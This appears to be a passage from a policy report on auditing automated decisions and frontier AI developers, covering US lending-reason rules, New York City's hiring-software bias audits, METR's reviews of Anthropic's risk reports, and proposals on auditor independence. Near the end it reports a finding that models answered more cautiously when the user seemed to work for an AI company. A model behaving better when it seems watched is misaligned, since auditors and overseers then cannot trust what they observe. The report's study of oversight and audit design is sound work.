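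In a 2022 guidance circular, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal regulator, took the position that these rules bar a lender from using a model so complex that the lender cannot identify the specific reasons for a refusal. In a footnote, the bureau described post hoc explanations as approximations and said lenders must be able to validate their accuracy, which it warned may be impossible for less interpretable models. In a second circular, in 2023, it told lenders not to choose the closest reason on its sample form if the real reason was not listed.

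Such guidance now carries less weight. In May 2025, under new leadership, the bureau withdrew 67 guidance documents in a single notice and said it would issue guidance only sparingly. Circulars were never binding on lenders. The withdrawal did not change the statute and regulation that require lenders to give accurate reasons, so auditors should take their criteria from those.

No rule requires an outside audit of the reasons, but government examiners sometimes look at them. In January 2025 the bureau reported that its examiners had told credit card lenders to test and validate the methods they used to pick the principal reasons. No other rule covered here has led to anything so close to a test of faithfulness. But examiners' findings about individual lenders are confidential, many lenders are never examined, and in April 2025 the bureau told its staff it would halve the number of examinations.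 Applicants can also sue, and a lender may then have to hand over documents about its model. Few people would sue over a single loan, particularly if the letter gives them no reason to suspect it is wrong.

### New York City's hiring audits

New York City went further than the credit rules by requiring an outside audit. Local Law 144 of 2021, which the city has enforced since 5 July 2023, covers software that scores or selects job candidates. An employer may use such software only if an independent auditor has examined it for bias within the past year, and the employer must publish a summary of the results.

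The city's rules prescribe the calculation. If the software selects candidates, the auditor works out the share selected in each group. If it only gives scores, she uses the share of each group that scored above the median for all candidates. Then she divides each group's rate by the highest group's rate:

$$\text{impact ratio}=\frac{\text{rate for the group}}{\text{rate for the group with the highest rate}}$$

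Suppose a tool has scored 500 men and 500 women.

| Group | Candidates | Above the median | Rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 500 | 275 | 55% | 1.00 |
| Women | 500 | 225 | 45% | 0.82 |

The auditor repeats this for racial and ethnic groups and for combinations such as Hispanic women, and may leave out groups that make up less than 2 percent of the data. The law does not cover age or disability. It also sets no minimum ratio, though many people compare the results with 0.80, a rule of thumb from federal guidelines on employment tests. An employer could publish a ratio of 0.40 and keep using the software, although it might then face a discrimination claim under other laws.

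Using the median can hide a large difference at the top of the list. If the employer in the example interviews only the 50 highest scorers, and 45 of them are men, then 9 percent of the men and 1 percent of the women get an interview. The ratio for interviews would be 0.11, while the published figure is 0.82.

The audit also leaves out everything the employer tells candidates about how the software works. At least ten business days before using the software, the employer must tell candidates which qualifications and characteristics it will assess. A notice might list "communication skills and relevant experience" when the software responds mainly to the year of graduation. The impact ratios would be the same if the notice were true, and the auditor has no duty to compare the notice with the model. The law gives rejected candidates no right to a reason, so the auditor has no individual explanations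 to test either.

For the 2024 study *Null Compliance*, Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers for the required documents. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The city's rules cover only software whose output outweighs every other factor or replaces human judgement, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs does. An outsider who finds no report therefore cannot tell whether the employer is breaking the law, has decided that the law does not apply, or uses no such software. Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance".

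The state comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, reviewed the city's enforcement in December 2025. The responsible department relied mostly on complaints and had received only two. One reason may be that operators at the city's information line failed to correctly route 75 percent of the test calls the comptroller's staff made. The department had also looked at 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies.

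*Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*, from the Center for Democracy and Technology, a US digital rights group, uses this law as a warning that a narrow audit requirement may hardly change what employers do. One advantage of the narrow requirement is that two competent auditors with the same data should get the same ratios. A city that wanted to test the notices as well could ask auditors to change each listed characteristic in a sample of applications and report how much the scores moved.

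### METR's reviews of Anthropic

The companies that develop the most capable AI models make public claims about risk as well as individual decisions. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, publishes risk reports on how dangerous it believes its models are. They discuss how much AI speeds up the company's own research, because people may have less time to notice and correct problems if models help build their successors. Outsiders cannot check most of the evidence, so Anthropic has asked METR, the non-profit evaluator, to compare the reports with what the company knows internally.

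In May, METR (2026) published its review of the section on automated research in Anthropic's February report. Anthropic had concluded that the risk of a catastrophe from AI automating research was very low. METR found the report's evidence inadequate and agreed with the conclusion only because of other evidence, including its own tests. The report relied partly on a staff survey with too few respondents and too coarse a set of answers, and Anthropic's summary counted one missing answer as a negative one. The explanation in a refusal letter can fail in the same way if the refusal is justified but the stated reasons do not support it.

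METR had much deeper access for the two reviews it published on 5 November. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR had the equivalent of roughly 2.5 full-time evaluators inside Anthropic between 12 August and 29 October, and that they interviewed employees about fifteen times. METR's list of what it saw, quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), includes benchmark scores for internal models, training metrics, and forecasts for a future model. But Anthropic could decline individual requests, and METR neither asked for nor received access to try the unreleased models itself (Brinsa, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, 2026), so it relied on Anthropic's records being genuine.

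In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), most of the team judged that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate, and its analysis of benchmark scores gave 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on the assumptions. The estimate covers only well-specified tasks, a limit that is easy to omit when repeating the figure. AP (2026), for example, reported that Anthropic was developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier.

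METR also found that Anthropic's August risk report had understated how much AI was accelerating research. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below 2. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the private indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better than "less than two".

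The gap between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in either figure. The wording matters because Anthropic's safety policy attaches consequences to a doubling. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought that those models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The public sentence was consistent with Anthropic's best estimate but left out the company's doubt about it, and someone with only the public version could not have noticed the omission.

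Cotra (2026) went further in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concluding from the published findings that Anthropic had crossed the policy's threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress". She works at METR but took no part in the project and had not seen the unredacted report. By her account, the threshold is met when progress is, or is expected to be, twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is a plausible cause. A few days earlier, in a filing for its stock market listing, Anthropic had said only that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

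### The evidence readers could not see

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the details could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions, disclose that evidence had been redacted and mark where the redactions mattered. According to Brinsa, METR acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

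A committee of the UK Parliament then asked for the full version. On 4 December Pip White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused in a letter to the committee's chair, Liam Byrne. White accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard for others to verify, and called this a trade-off that the company continues to assess. Byrne (2026) replied the same day. He recognised the case for not publishing commercial secrets but argued that the company could still share them with a committee in confidence, and he asked for the report on those terms by 11 December.

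Byrne's request resembles the arrangement in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, where the company shows its secrets to a public body, which decides what to pass on. EU law obliges a credit agency to do this, whereas Anthropic's letters and METR's access both depend on what the company is willing to share. A refused borrower in Vienna therefore has a stronger claim to have somebody look at the evidence than the parliamentary committee does, at least until the committee tries to compel disclosure.

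### The White House accord and the state laws

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments released on 29 September 2026. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the deadlines they agreed on in December. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team to monitor the safety of its models, hire an external auditor, and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review its compliance.

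Stan notes that no date is set for the auditors to finish their work, so a company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract. Companies will also be hiring auditors a month before they must have their own standards in place for the audits. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report, the controls should ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". This concerns what models do, and none of the published deadlines requires an auditor to check whether a model's explanations of its decisions are true.

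Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* describes laws on outside audits that three states passed in 2026. The coalition is an advocacy group that commented on the Illinois bill's wording and testified for the California bills, so it is not a neutral judge of their merits.

| State | Law | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois | SB 315 | Requires developers of the most advanced models to have an independent audit every year, with rules on auditors' access and on keeping and publishing the results |
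| California | SB 813 | Has a state agency convene working groups to set standards for organisations that verify AI systems |
| California | AB 1405 | Creates a state register of AI auditors and bars anyone not on it from offering or conducting an AI audit |
| Virginia | HB 797 | Directs a state commission to study and recommend a licensing system for auditors |

Illinois is the only one of the three that makes developers undergo an audit. Its law also requires them to write, publish and update a framework for managing catastrophic risks. An audit of whether a company follows its own framework is a process check, and it would be easier to pass if the framework is vague. Depending on how California defines an audit, its register may also apply to people who aren't paid auditors, such as a journalist or academic who sends test applications to a lender's website.

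Congress has not passed an equivalent law. The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a discussion draft from June, has a subtitle on transparency, independent verification and whistleblowers.

### Who chooses, pays and publishes

Employers in New York and platforms that need audits under the EU's Digital Services Act can choose and pay their own auditors. New York excludes auditors who helped develop or use the software or who have a financial interest in the employer or vendor, but the audit fee does not disqualify anyone. If an auditor publishes embarrassing results, the client may still hire someone else the following year.

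METR avoids part of this problem because it took no payment from Anthropic. It is funded by donations, though it accepts free access and model use from AI companies. The criteria in Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) rule out evaluators who hold Anthropic shares or depend on the company financially or operationally. Operational independence is difficult in practice, because METR cannot do this kind of review without Anthropic's data and needs the company's consent to do another.

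METR's right to publish grew over the autumn. When METR (2026) assessed Claude Mythos 5.1 in September, Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR signed off on it. In October Anthropic could veto the whole of *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), but it made no redactions, and its comments led only to minor changes. By November Anthropic could redact non-public information, but METR could tell readers about the redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted information. The right to disclose this is worth copying, because readers who know that evidence is missing can at least discount the conclusion.

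Nobody has yet settled what an audit of an advanced AI model should include. In an older statement, *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR said it had not meant to claim that it had audited anything. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the White House accord does not define who qualifies as an assessor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality. She proposes minimum qualifications, disclosure of commercial ties, independent quality review and, where appropriate, accreditation. Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assessments and would gain from such rules, but her criticism of the accord is still correct. Much of her list would also suit audits of credit models.

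CDT's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* argues that outside assessment can involve fewer conflicts of interest and a wider range of expertise than purely internal reviews. Anthropic argues that it cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors, but that it can show this material to evaluators who then report their conclusions. The Transparency Coalition compares AI auditors to accounting firms, which stake their reputations on a client's figures. It cites Arthur Andersen, which collapsed after signing off on the accounts of the energy company Enron.

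That example also supports the critics, because Andersen had a great deal to lose and still approved Enron's accounts. Congress responded in 2002 by setting up a public board to inspect the auditors of listed companies, rather than relying on reputation, and by having independent directors hire those auditors instead of managers. The accord's board committees will review whether a company has kept its promises, but the published dates do not give them the choice of auditor.

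In *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Krywko reports other objections, mostly to Anthropic's plan to place evaluators inside AI companies. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, expects that auditors given a badge, a desk and an invitation to Friday drinks will find it hard to criticise people who have become their friends. Lilian Edwards, a law professor who also directs a consultancy, calls the arrangement a recipe for "cultural capture". Both distrust the company's right to redact, even though Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said the company will not remove a finding just because it is unfavourable.

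METR's reviews provide some evidence against the fear of capture. After eleven weeks at the company, METR's staff publicly reported that a risk report had understated the acceleration. One case cannot show what would happen after several years, or with an auditor who needed the fee. The objection to redactions also remains, since outsiders cannot judge whether the hidden evidence supports METR's conclusions.

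An auditor's distance from the developer also causes problems. Chiodo argues that even a million documents are useless to an auditor who cannot talk to the people who wrote them, and that an audit team needs an expert for every role on the development team. Such experts are scarce. Models may also behave differently when auditors test them. Krywko reports that the non-profit lab Transluce gave models the same tasks while varying the apparent identity of the user. The effects were small on average, but answers tended to be more cautious when the user appeared to work for an AI company. An auditor working from a company account might therefore see slightly better behaviour than the public does.

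CDT warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment could do more to protect AI companies than the people their systems affect. Legislators could reduce that risk by having a public body assign auditors from a register and pay them from a levy on the companies. Companies would then have no say in who audited them or whether the same auditor returned, but they would still control much of the evidence unless the law also gave auditors a right to see it.
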